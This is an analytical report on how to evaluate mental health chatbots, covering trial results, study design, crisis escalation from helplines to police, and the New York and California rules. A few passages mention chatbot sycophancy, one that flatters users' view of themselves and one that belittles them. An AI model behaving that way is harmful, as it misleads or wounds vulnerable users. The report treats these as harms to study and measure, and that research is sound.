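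Some benefits are real but narrower than users' comments suggest. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 486 US students and gave some of them an app called Flourish, which suggests activities such as thanking a friend. After six weeks, these students had more positive feelings (by 0.33 standard deviations) and somewhat less loneliness than those on a waiting list. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. When asked what using the app had been like, 58% volunteered that their overall well-being had improved. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker and a third holds shares in it. Several of the positive results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and one or two of them may be due to chance because the study measured more than a dozen outcomes.

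A trial that gave new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot found no reduction in anxiety or depression over a year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*; Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*).

Reviews that pool the trials find a small benefit for depression and little or none for anxiety.

| Review | Depression | Anxiety |
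|---|---|---|
| 20 trials of generative AI | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| Chatbots using cognitive behavioural therapy | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17), ten trials | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09), eight trials |

The numbers are standard deviations, and negative ones favour the chatbot. An effect of −0.21 means the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The first row comes from Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), a summary of a meta-analysis published in November 2026. A stricter calculation widened that row's range for depression to include zero. The second row comes from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*.

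Reviewers disagree about how good these trials are. The review of generative AI rated 14 of its 20 trials at high risk of bias. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* rated none of its 11 trials at high risk, though missing data was a common problem. It still rated the certainty of the evidence on depression as very low, because the results varied so much and researchers may have left disappointing trials unpublished.

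The generative AI review also found that these chatbots were more engaging and showed more empathy than older, scripted ones. They did not produce a stronger alliance than other chatbots or conversation partners, and it remains unclear whether the generative model adds any clinical benefit.

### Change without a comparison group

Companies can easily ask users how they feel at sign-up and again a month later. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) describes such a survey of 1,284 new users of Ash, the mental health chatbot whose conversations Stamatis and colleagues had studied. Three of the four researchers behind the survey work for or are affiliated with Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

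After four weeks, average life satisfaction had risen from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home slightly more often. The changes were small, between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations. With so many people, they are very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is difficult to work out what caused them.

Like crisis callers, people who download a mental health app may be at a low point that would have passed anyway. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a month after a single session with a chatbot, people's distress about a breakup had fallen by 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 in the control group. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the full 9.84 points, nearly four times its actual advantage of 2.58.

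The Ash study also included only people who answered at week four, which can exaggerate improvement if people who get worse are more likely to drop out. Suppose 100 people start using an app, and over the month 50 improve by one point and 50 get worse by one point. The average change is zero. But if 40 of those who improved answer at the end, and only 20 of those who got worse, the average change among those who answer is (40 − 20) ÷ 60, a gain of 0.33 points. The people in the Ash study were heavy users. They opened the app on a median of 19 days out of 28 and logged a median of 39 hours, though the app may have been open but idle for some of that time.

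People who used Ash on more days did slightly better, but active days explained only about 1% of the variation in life satisfaction at week four. The number of messages they sent did not predict any of the changes in daily functioning. Even the small link with active days may exist because people who feel better find it easier to keep up a habit.

Van Swearingen and colleagues usefully checked for a specific harm, that a flattering chatbot might have inflated users' view of themselves. They asked users whether they had special abilities that others lacked. The average answer didn't change, but if 13 users (1%) had moved from the lowest answer to the highest, the average would have risen by only 0.03 points on the four-point scale, and this study couldn't reliably detect a change that small. Counting the people whose answers jumped would be a better test.

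Before-and-after data can still be useful. If most users got markedly worse, a company would have good reason to investigate at once. A pilot can also show whether people will answer the questions. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pilot, run for Spring Health with 125 people who were paid to use an early chatbot for about an hour a week.

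### Who took part

The studies with the most informative comparisons mostly involved people at low risk, and they tested models that companies have since replaced.

| Study | Participants | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK adults, general population | GPT-4o, version of May 2024 |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults, general population | Llama-3.1-70B, steered |
| Shi and colleagues | Adults recruited online | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT |
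| Heinz and colleagues | Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorder risk | Therabot |
| Cachia and colleagues | US students, in late 2024 | Flourish, built on several models |
| Van Swearingen and colleagues | People who signed up in the first half of 2026 | Ash |

Luettgau and colleagues avoided studying people in crisis for ethical reasons. The Therabot trial came closest to studying high-risk users, and its staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial's good results therefore come from a chatbot supervised by people.

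By late 2026, newer models had replaced GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some findings probably carry over to the newer models because they depend partly on human habits, such as people's tendency to choose again whatever they had last time. Findings about how often a model gives harmful advice carry over much less well.

None of these trials used suicidal behaviour as its main outcome, and the generative AI review found that trials reported little about safety. These trials therefore can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicide attempts.

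Researchers could learn a little more from data they already have. All 11 trials in the depression review used the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire whose ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The review combined the total scores. If the trial teams released the answers to the ninth question by group, reviewers could pool them and look for a difference in suicidal thoughts.

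### A feasible trial

An evaluator with access to a large chatbot service could do much better, mostly with methods that hospitals and drug companies already use.

The evaluator should ask for consent at a calm moment, such as when someone opens an account or changes a setting, and never during a crisis. Users should be able to agree to surveys without sharing transcripts, and to withdraw later. The evaluator must get consent before randomly assigning users to a version of the chatbot, because otherwise one version might persuade more people to take part than the other.

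The evaluator randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of the chatbot and keeps them on it across all their devices for a set period, such as three months. Both versions should first pass a response audit. Morrin suggests comparing levels of sycophancy and different ways of ending a conversation. To test sycophancy, an evaluator can compare the current version with a less sycophantic one, since it would be hard to justify making a chatbot more sycophantic for distressed users.

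A comparison between versions can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. With a new product, the evaluator can make half the volunteers wait for access, but many of them will use a rival, so the evaluator has to ask what they used. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, addressed this problem in a small trial. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone, so they could separate the value of the special design from the value of talking to any chatbot. A web page can also be a useful comparison. In a pilot with 45 students, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, found that people kept up mindfulness practice in 53.3% of weeks with a web page, 42.3% with a general chatbot and 71.4% with a specialised one, though the groups were too small for firm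 conclusions.

A trial comparing versions of a chatbot can measure users' experience separately from their outcomes. At the end of a conversation, users report whether they felt safe, how much they liked the chatbot and how much they want to continue. One and three months later, an interviewer who doesn't know which version each user had asks about the main outcome, such as suicidal thoughts, and about sleep and the people they have confided in.

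To link transcripts to health records, the company gives each participant a random code and sends the names and codes, but no transcripts, to the health service. The health service finds each participant's records of admissions, self-harm and medication, replaces the names with the codes and returns the records. Researchers then see each transcript beside the matching record in a secure system that doesn't let them copy anything out. Morrin also recommends using as little data as possible and strictly limiting who has access.

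Removing names from the records isn't enough to protect privacy, because a transcript may also mention a user's employer, her street or her brother's drinking, and the brother hasn't consented. Software can strip out most such details, but someone has to check a sample for any it missed. The evaluator should also report how many users refused to share their conversations, since those who agree may trust the chatbot more.

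People who stop using the chatbot are still part of the trial. In this invented example, each version has 1,000 users, and after three months the evaluator asks all of them, including those who stopped, about renewed suicidal thoughts.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Still using it | 600 | 900 |
| Renewed thoughts among them | 180 (30%) | 297 (33%) |
| Stopped using it | 400 | 100 |
| Renewed thoughts among them | 200 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
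| **Renewed thoughts, all users** | **380 (38%)** | **347 (34.7%)** |

Version A looks better among people still using the chatbot but is worse among everyone assigned to it, because it drove away many people who went on to do badly. To detect this, the evaluator needs a way to contact users outside the app and has to count every user under the version they were assigned. Health records can provide some of the missing data on people who don't answer.

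Both versions need the same crisis safeguards, and trained staff have to be available whenever the chatbot is. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes the safeguards in a trial of Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot for people with depression and anxiety. One model classified suicide risk, and human moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content. The protocol should state who reads a flagged message, how quickly, and when they may contact the user or someone else.

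Staff in the Therabot trial intervened 15 times among about 106 users, so a trial of 5,000 similar people might need around 700 interventions. A trial in the general population would need fewer per person. Close supervision also makes the chatbot safer in the trial than it will be for the public, so the evaluator should report every intervention and consider reducing supervision in stages if early results are reassuring.

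An independent committee should compare the two versions at fixed points and stop the trial if one is clearly doing harm. It should look at admissions and self-harm as well as flagged messages, since more disclosures don't necessarily mean more danger.

Suicide attempts and deaths are too rare for one trial of ordinary size to reliably detect an effect on them. But if participants agree to long-term linkage with their health and death records, researchers can keep counting these events for years after the last survey and combine the results of several trials.

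## Deciding when to refer, interrupt or call for help

In the Therabot trial, staff could step in when a participant seemed to be in danger. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people has to decide in advance what should happen in that situation. The chatbot can keep talking, ask directly about suicide, help the user make a safety plan, suggest a helpline or connect the user to a person. The company can also interrupt the conversation, switch to another model, alert someone the user knows or call the emergency services. The later options give the user less control. They are likely to reduce felt safety, which includes freedom from coercion, so they need to prevent enough harm to justify reducing it.

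### What 53 people did after confiding in an AI

People in crisis often choose a chatbot to avoid the people a safety protocol would refer them to. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 33% of the 53 respondents feared being judged by others, 32% had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% didn't want to be a burden. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived in an area they described as homophobic.

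About 44% of respondents used the chatbot to vent, 19% asked for advice and 11% looked for information, such as what a symptom meant. Nearly four in five were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers considered a positive step: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, and about 38% turned to another person (20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative). A further 16% went to sleep. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had steadied them until they could phone their regular therapist in the morning.

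Some of these people might have taken the same step without the chatbot, and the survey had no comparison group. It also recruited through a mental health charity, whose readers may be more willing than most to seek help.

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest advocates for groups such as students and rural communities. The experts considered human contact essential but recognised that it can be too big a first step. One suggested that a chatbot ask whether the user has a person or place to go to the next day. Another suggested that it go through the people in the user's life and work out who might be supportive.

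The researchers propose, based on the survey and interviews, that AI should act as a bridge to other people. They define a responsible reply as one that makes the user more prepared to take a positive step while calming any intention to do harm. The chatbot would help the user choose someone to contact, work out what to say and perhaps rehearse it. They acknowledge that this may not suit a user in immediate danger.

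The proposal is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. The survey shows that some users move from a chatbot to a person, but it doesn't show that a chatbot designed as a bridge would lead more users to do so. The researchers suggest measuring how prepared users say they are, but that would be another surrogate measure, so an evaluator would still need to ask users a week or two later whether they had talked to anyone.

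### Talking, asking and planning

Continuing the conversation is the least intrusive option, but clinicians haven't settled whether it is the safest. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* (2025) describes a test of six models on messages about suicide, violence, abuse and psychosis. Four clinicians developed a five-part standard for replies, which included inviting the user to keep talking. Claude and Grok 3 scored 0.83 out of 1 on this part, while the other four models rarely or never did it.

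Sentio leaves open whether a chatbot should keep talking or stop and insist that the user contact someone. Continuing might support the user until a person can respond, but stopping might be more responsible because a chatbot can't keep anyone physically safe. The study scored replies, so it can't show which approach leads to less harm. An abrupt ending seems more likely to make a user feel rejected, which is a reason to keep talking while the chatbot tries something else.

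The next step is to ask directly about suicide, which on average does no measurable harm in studies of surveys and interviews. The bigger difficulty in a chat may be getting an honest answer, because a user who thinks that saying yes will bring the police has good reason to say no. The chatbot can explain who will see the answer and what would happen next, provided that the company will act as described. Some users may disclose less after this explanation, so an evaluator should compare different versions and use a confidential survey to check how many users at risk did not tell the chatbot.

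A safety plan is a short list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and steps to make the user's surroundings safer. The user writes it and decides when to use it, so making one should reduce felt safety very little. As with the plans that crisis-line callers made, the evaluator should judge it by what happens when suicidal thoughts return, rather than by whether they return. The evaluator should ask users whose thoughts did return whether they opened the plan, what they did next and whether they came to harm.

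### From a helpline number to a conversation

None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call, and went to sleep without calling. Others felt dismissed. Twenty-eight had never tried a helpline. Of the 25 who had, only three said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis.

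This is weak evidence about suicidal users because only four respondents had been actively suicidal. Even if the chatbot had shown all 53 respondents a helpline number, a result of none in 53 would be compatible with a true uptake of up to about 5.5%. It probably didn't show everyone a number, so the upper limit is higher.

Other evidence suggests that giving people only a helpline number rarely leads to a call. Ajmani and colleagues cite research on search engines and social media in which few people acted on helpline notices shown without context. Referrals from counsellors seem to do better, since between 40% and 50% of people followed them up in the national hotline and krisenchat studies. But these people had already chosen to talk to a counsellor, so the comparison can't show that more personal referrals from a chatbot would work as well.

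A notice can be useful even if few people act on it. If 1% of the estimated 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week called a helpline because of a notice, that would be 12,000 people. A small notice beside the conversation may not bother the others much, but a chatbot that repeats the helpline number in every reply could frustrate many of them.

An evaluator measuring uptake has to track what users do after they see the helpline notice. Suppose 10,000 users see it, 300 tap it, 180 reach a counsellor and 120 talk for more than a few minutes. A company could report an uptake of 3% by counting taps or 1.2% by counting the longer conversations. Neither figure would show how many users called from another phone or how many would have called anyway. The evaluator could ask about calls from other phones at follow-up, and could estimate how many calls the notice produced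 by randomly varying its wording or timing while keeping the helpline available to every user.

A chatbot can also offer to connect the user to a counsellor in the same window. It could pass on a summary the user has approved, so she doesn't have to start again. This removes some of the effort, but not the fear of being judged. Shi and colleagues found that a five-minute chat with a stranger made people see humans as less judgemental than they had expected. A brief first contact with a counsellor might do the same, although the people in that experiment weren't in crisis.

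Live connections also need staff. If 12,000 people a week accepted one and each conversation lasted half an hour, counsellors would spend 6,000 hours a week talking to them. If each counsellor spent 25 hours a week in conversations, the service would need 240 counsellors, plus more to cover the night-time peak. A user who accepted the offer and then faced a long wait could feel more alone than if the chatbot had never made it.

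### Interrupting the conversation or changing the model

OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations describes moving these conversations to safer models, adding reminders to take breaks in long sessions and expanding access to crisis helplines. OpenAI's published results, such as the fall in poor replies and the share of teenagers who paused or stopped after a break reminder, don't show whether anyone was safer afterwards. Some of those teenagers would have stopped at about that time anyway.

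An interruption can protect a user if a conversation is reinforcing a delusion or going in circles at four in the morning. But if it comes just after she has disclosed something for the first time, and the tone suddenly changes, she may decide that disclosing it was a mistake and say less next time. A new model that doesn't have the earlier messages could make this worse by asking her to repeat them.

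A company can test these effects by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that explains the switch or one that switches silently, with the same safety standard for both. The evaluator would record whether users felt judged, kept talking about the danger and accepted help. Fewer alarming messages after the switch could mean that users were calmer or that they had stopped confiding.

Memory affects these decisions too. In a letter to California's governor about a child safety bill, OpenAI praised lawmakers for preserving access to safety-critical features, including responsible uses of memory. A chatbot that remembers last week's disclosure may recognise danger in an ambiguous message today. It could also keep returning to a subject the user no longer wants to discuss, so users need a way to see and delete what it remembers.

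### Calls from people at imminent risk

The best evidence on involving other people comes from crisis lines. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk*, asked counsellors at eight US centres to record what they did when they believed a caller was at imminent risk. Over nine months in 2012, 132 counsellors reported on 491 such calls. Some people may have called more than once, so the figures count calls, not callers.

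The network's policy was to seek the caller's cooperation and use the least invasive step that would keep the caller alive. Counsellors could send help without consent only as a last resort, because an unwanted rescue can be traumatic and may deter people from asking for help again.

| Step | With the caller's agreement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller acts to reduce the danger, for example with a safety plan | 43.6% | Not applicable |
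| Centre follows up later | 28.9% | Not applicable |
| Another person helps keep the caller safe | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Mobile crisis team visits | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Police, sheriff or ambulance service responds | 19.1% | 24.6% |

Counsellors could take several steps on one call. They rarely involved a friend or relative without consent, but sent emergency services without consent more often than with it.

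They also rated how engaged the caller was with them, which is related to felt safety but not the same thing. Engaged callers were much more likely to cooperate and much less likely to have help forced on them.

| | High engagement (351 calls) | Low engagement (121 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller agreed to at least one step | 87.2% | 49.6% |
| Risk fell enough that emergency services weren't needed | 47.3% | 19.0% |
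| Counsellor intervened without consent | 18.2% | 53.7% |

The pattern remained after Gould and colleagues adjusted for suicide attempts in progress, intoxication, and callers' reasons for dying and sense of purpose. Counsellors also knew less about callers who were less engaged, so losing a caller's trust may make it harder to judge the danger.

But engagement may not have caused these differences. The same counsellor rated everything after the call, and one who had just sent the police against a caller's wishes may have remembered that caller as less engaged. Cooperating also makes a caller seem more engaged. The researchers considered it unethical and impractical to ask people at imminent risk for consent to a follow-up, so nobody knows whether those who avoided a rescue stayed safe. The study therefore suggests that trust makes coercion necessary less often, but it doesn't show that trust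 prevents deaths.

In 99 calls, a suicide attempt was already in progress. Emergency services responded to 76.8% of these, with or without consent, compared with 37.9% in an earlier study that predated the policy. Counsellors judged in only ten calls that the danger had eased enough to avoid a rescue. An attempt in progress usually needs an emergency response, even when the caller is warm and cooperative.

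Volunteers intervened without consent on 42.7% of their calls and paid staff on 23.7%. Volunteers averaged 6.6 hours a week answering calls, compared with 28.5 for paid staff, so lack of practice may explain part of the gap. A company that uses human reviewers should have several of them judge the same conversations independently, to find out whether a user's chance of a police visit depends on the reviewer.

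### Alerting someone the user knows

A relative may be able to sit with a user, take away something dangerous or drive her to hospital. The user may also feel betrayed by the alert, particularly if the chatbot seemed confidential. The 2012 calls involved almost no unwanted alerts, so the study provides little evidence about their effects.

Choosing the right contact is difficult because a painful event in a relationship often triggers the crisis. A user who named her husband as her emergency contact last year may be afraid of him now. The company can let users choose a contact in advance and change it at any time. Before sending an alert, the chatbot can ask whether that person is still safe to involve and offer to reach someone else.

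For teenagers, the contact is usually a parent. In the dispute over ChatGPT's parental controls, testers complained that alerts never arrived. An unreliable alert could be worse than none, because teenagers who know about it may hide their thoughts, and parents who rely on it may assume nothing is wrong when no alert comes. An evaluator should therefore measure missed and late alerts as well as false ones, and ask both parent and child what happened next.

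### Sending the police

A chatbot has to judge danger from text alone, and imminent danger is rare, so even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose that in a million conversations, 100 users are in imminent danger, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the others, or about 1,000 people. If the company sent the police to everyone flagged, about 11 in every 12 visits would go to people who were not in imminent danger.

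Now suppose the chatbot first asks the flagged users about their plans, and 60 of the 90 in danger say they have plans, as do 40 of the 1,000 others. Police visits would fall from 1,090 to 100, 60 of them to people in danger. The other 30 people in danger would deny having plans and receive no visit, though human reviewers might identify some of them. The numbers are invented, but they show why evaluators have to count both unwanted visits and missed emergencies.

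An emergency visit can protect someone who has already begun a suicide attempt. It can also frighten the user, reveal the crisis to neighbours or lead to admission to a locked ward. Staff also need to know where the user is, and the address on the account may be out of date.

### Hospital treatment without consent

A police visit can lead to involuntary hospitalisation, which doctors in the United States order an estimated 1.2 million times a year. Comparing hospitalised patients with those released would give a misleading estimate of the effect of hospitalisation, because doctors try to admit the people in most danger. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) avoided this problem by using differences between doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

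Patients there are assigned to doctors almost at random, and some doctors hospitalise more readily than others. Suppose one doctor evaluates 10,000 patients and hospitalises 8,000, while another hospitalises 6,000 of 10,000 similar patients. If 20 more of the first doctor's patients die, those deaths can be attributed to the 2,000 extra hospitalisations, an increase of one percentage point in the risk of death for those patients. This works only if the two doctors affect later deaths differently through their choice to hospitalise, and not through some other difference in how they treat people.

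Emanuel and colleagues estimated that hospitalisation raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. That would mean about 21 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 11. The chance of a violent crime charge rose by 2.6 points from a base of 3.3%.

These results cover only patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. According to Public Source, a Pittsburgh news organisation, such patients make up about 40% of the people hospitalised involuntarily in the county. The results don't apply to patients in such clear danger that nearly every doctor would admit them, so they don't justify ending involuntary hospitalisation altogether. The study also combines deaths by suicide and overdose, so it doesn't show that suicides alone nearly doubled.

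The study doesn't measure the effect of a police visit either. Once officials approve a referral, the police take the person to hospital for evaluation, so patients who were later released had usually been through this too. Doctors also usually offered released patients voluntary outpatient care, so the study doesn't compare hospitalisation with being left alone.

Hospitalised patients lost work and earnings, and those who had not recently used a homeless shelter became more likely to need one. The researchers found no sign that hospitalisation meaningfully changed how much outpatient care patients used or whether they took prescribed medicines. They suggest the disruption to work and housing may explain part of the harm.

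Feeling coerced may also do harm. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, and other work linking perceived coercion to lower satisfaction with care. Patients who were more unwell may have faced more coercion, so these findings don't establish that coercion was the cause. Evaluators still have good reason to ask people who received an emergency response whether they felt forced, and to follow them for months afterwards.

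### What California and New York require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer users who express either to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets out the other main duty, which is to notify users that they aren't talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing one. Neither section requires operators to count referrals or report what happens to users. Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

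California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots for users of any age. A second state law, Adam's Law, adds protections for children. It is named for Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

| Law | Required response | What operators must count or assess | User outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer | No count in the sections on protocols and notices | None required |
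| SB 243 | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral notices issued each year | None required |
| Adam's Law | Refer children, with a further step if the threat is imminent | Risks to children, before launch or a major change | No routine follow-up |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include crisis referrals, and operators must publish details of the protocol online. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they use.

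The number of notices will be hard to interpret. It could double because the chatbot has more users, more of them are in danger, the detector has improved or false alarms have increased. The report "shall include only" the listed information, so an operator can't add the number of conversations or the share of users who contacted a helpline. The law separately requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the annual report doesn't include that measurement. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts arose and to undergo regular independent audits, but lawmakers dropped both requirements. Even that draft would have counted what users disclosed without tracking what happened to them afterward.

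Most of Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) takes effect in July 2027. If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. An operator that notifies a parent must tell the child it is doing so, and it can't choose this option if it would put the child at risk of serious harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes parental alerts as compulsory, but the statute allows the direct connection instead.

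By default, children will also have a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. An operator will need to plan for a child who reaches the limit while describing danger, for example by opening the helpline connection before the session ends.

Operators must assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also submit to independent audits. The assessment must summarise any evaluations of harm and cite the tests and research consulted. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. These requirements do not include following up with children who used the chatbot.

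The law does impose duties after one kind of outcome. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep relevant records for at least three years. An operator that never follows up with users will usually learn of such a case only if a family, a journalist or a lawyer gets in touch.

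## Weighing users' experience against harm

New York and California require chatbot operators to refer users in danger to crisis services. Neither state tells operators how to choose between a version that makes more users feel safe and one that may protect more users from harm. An evaluator making that choice should first decide why felt safety matters, because the reason affects how much weight to give felt safety.

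### Three reasons to count felt safety

Felt safety may be evidence of benefit, but only if changes that make more users feel safe reliably come with less harm, and nobody has shown this for chatbots or crisis lines. *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar link in health care, reviewing 30 studies that compared patients' experience of care with measures such as medical errors. Seven found a consistent positive association, six found none and 17 had mixed results. No study linked a worse experience to better safety, which is mildly encouraging. But none was a randomised trial, all concerned hospital or specialist care, and King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

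Felt safety may also help users by keeping them engaged. For this to happen, feeling safe would have to make users stay or come back, and staying would have to leave them better off than leaving. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues for the first condition. A teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a stock helpline message may feel dismissed and stop looking for help. That is plausible, but the paper presents no new data, and half of its 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot.

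The second link is more doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots promised confidentiality or invited them to keep talking tended to rely on AI more (correlations of 0.28 and 0.24). Reliance may have come first, but an evaluator can't count extra time spent with a chatbot as a benefit.

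Finally, felt safety may matter in itself. If a chatbot belittles a woman for an hour, that hour is bad for her even if she is fine a month later. Health economists call the value of how care feels, apart from its results, process utility. *Economic evaluation of process utility* gives the example of treating an artery that has narrowed again with either a pill or an operation. If both worked equally well, the usual measure of health gain, which combines length and quality of life, would rate them the same, even though patients might clearly prefer one. This reason for valuing felt safety applies as long as users care how a chatbot treats them, and most people do. It is harder to decide how much felt safety should count. In *Valuing patients' experiences of healthcare processes*, Ryan, Kinghorn and colleagues (2014) say it is unclear how much such experiences are worth relative to other health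 outcomes.

An evaluator who accepts all three reasons can easily count the same benefit twice. Suppose a gentler version makes 500 more users feel safe, and ten fewer come to harm because some of the 500 stay long enough to accept help. The evaluator can credit the version with ten fewer harms and 500 better experiences. Adding a bonus because felt safety prevents harm would count the ten again. Once outcome data cover all users, only the third reason justifies separate credit. Similarly, if the evaluator already counts humiliation as a harm, it shouldn't also lower the score for felt safety.

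### What people who have been suicidal want measured

Ropaj, Haddock and Pratt (2023), in *Developing a consensus of recovery from suicidal ideations and behaviours*, asked UK adults who had been suicidal in the previous five years to rate statements about recovery. The first round had 196 respondents, 97 of whom also completed the second. The researchers kept any statement that at least 80% rated as essential or important.

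Respondents wanted relief from suicidal thoughts but didn't define recovery as their absence. About 91% endorsed no longer being dominated by the thoughts, and 87% endorsed learning to live well even if the thoughts continued. Feeling safe to talk about them was endorsed by 90.3%, though Ropaj and colleagues classed this as something that helps recovery, not as part of its definition. And 84.5% agreed that being offered only a list of crisis numbers hinders recovery.

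The panel endorsed 110 statements in all, so the study is a good guide to what an evaluator should consider measuring but a poor guide to which goal matters more when two conflict.

*Adapting a codesign process with young people to prioritize outcomes* (Knowles, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes work with 28 young people in New Zealand and the UK who had experience of self-harm, either their own or that of a friend or relative. Eight of them ranked the outcomes in a workshop. Better coping got ten votes, a safer, more accepting environment at home and school got eight, less self-harm got two, and staying in therapy got none.

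The young people distrusted a fall in self-harm as a measure because a person might have replaced it with something else that nobody was counting. One predicted that the reduction would come "second to coping and feeling safer" and might happen because of them. A trial that measured self-harm, coping and felt safety could test that prediction. The safety the young people voted for also included feeling safe to speak to parents, teachers and friends. A teenager who feels safe with a chatbot but still can't talk to anyone at home would not have that kind of safety.

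*Measuring outcomes in self-harm trials* (House, 2020) explains why researchers still mostly count repeated self-harm. Repetition is the biggest known risk factor for later suicide, and hospitals keep reliable records of the episodes they treat. But 75% to 80% of people who go to hospital after harming themselves don't do so again within a year, so a trial needs many participants to detect a change. House agrees that researchers have overemphasised repetition, and chose quality of life as the main outcome for one of his own trials.

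People at risk also want protection. Of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents who had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 66% considered it very or extremely important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. Across the whole sample, honesty about uncertainty and limits ranked first of seven qualities (4.46 out of 5). Emotional warmth ranked last, though respondents still valued it (3.99). Developers would be wrong to treat warmth as all that these users want.

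An evaluator can respect these priorities and still measure serious harm. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care*, a British pilot trial, proposed that a larger trial use repeat self-harm leading to a return to the emergency department within six months as its main outcome. The secondary outcomes included patients' ratings of their relationship with staff. A chatbot trial could also measure coping and whether users have someone they can talk to.

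### Letting later outcomes decide

On one view, the evaluator should choose whichever version leaves fewer people seriously harmed, and use ratings only as an early clue. Trials in which popular forms of help, such as debriefing, did no measurable good support this view. If a service exists to protect people, their gratitude doesn't make up for its failure to do so.

If two versions of an AI system have identical later outcomes but one routinely humiliates users, an evaluator who counts only those outcomes has no reason to prefer the other. Counting humiliation as a harm solves this problem, but it means accepting that felt safety matters in itself, and the evaluator must then decide how humiliation compares with a suicide attempt. Evaluators who rely only on later outcomes also have no guidance during the months or years before the data arrive.

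### Treating users as the authority

Others think users should decide what is safe for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2005) defines paternalism as interfering with a person against their will and justifying it by claiming to benefit or protect them. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) sets out two arguments against it. The practical one is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than refusing it would. The other is that paternalism violates people's right to autonomy, even if it turns out well.

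Users know things that a company doesn't. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being hospitalized because nobody else could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. A reviewer who read only that person's latest messages might never learn this.

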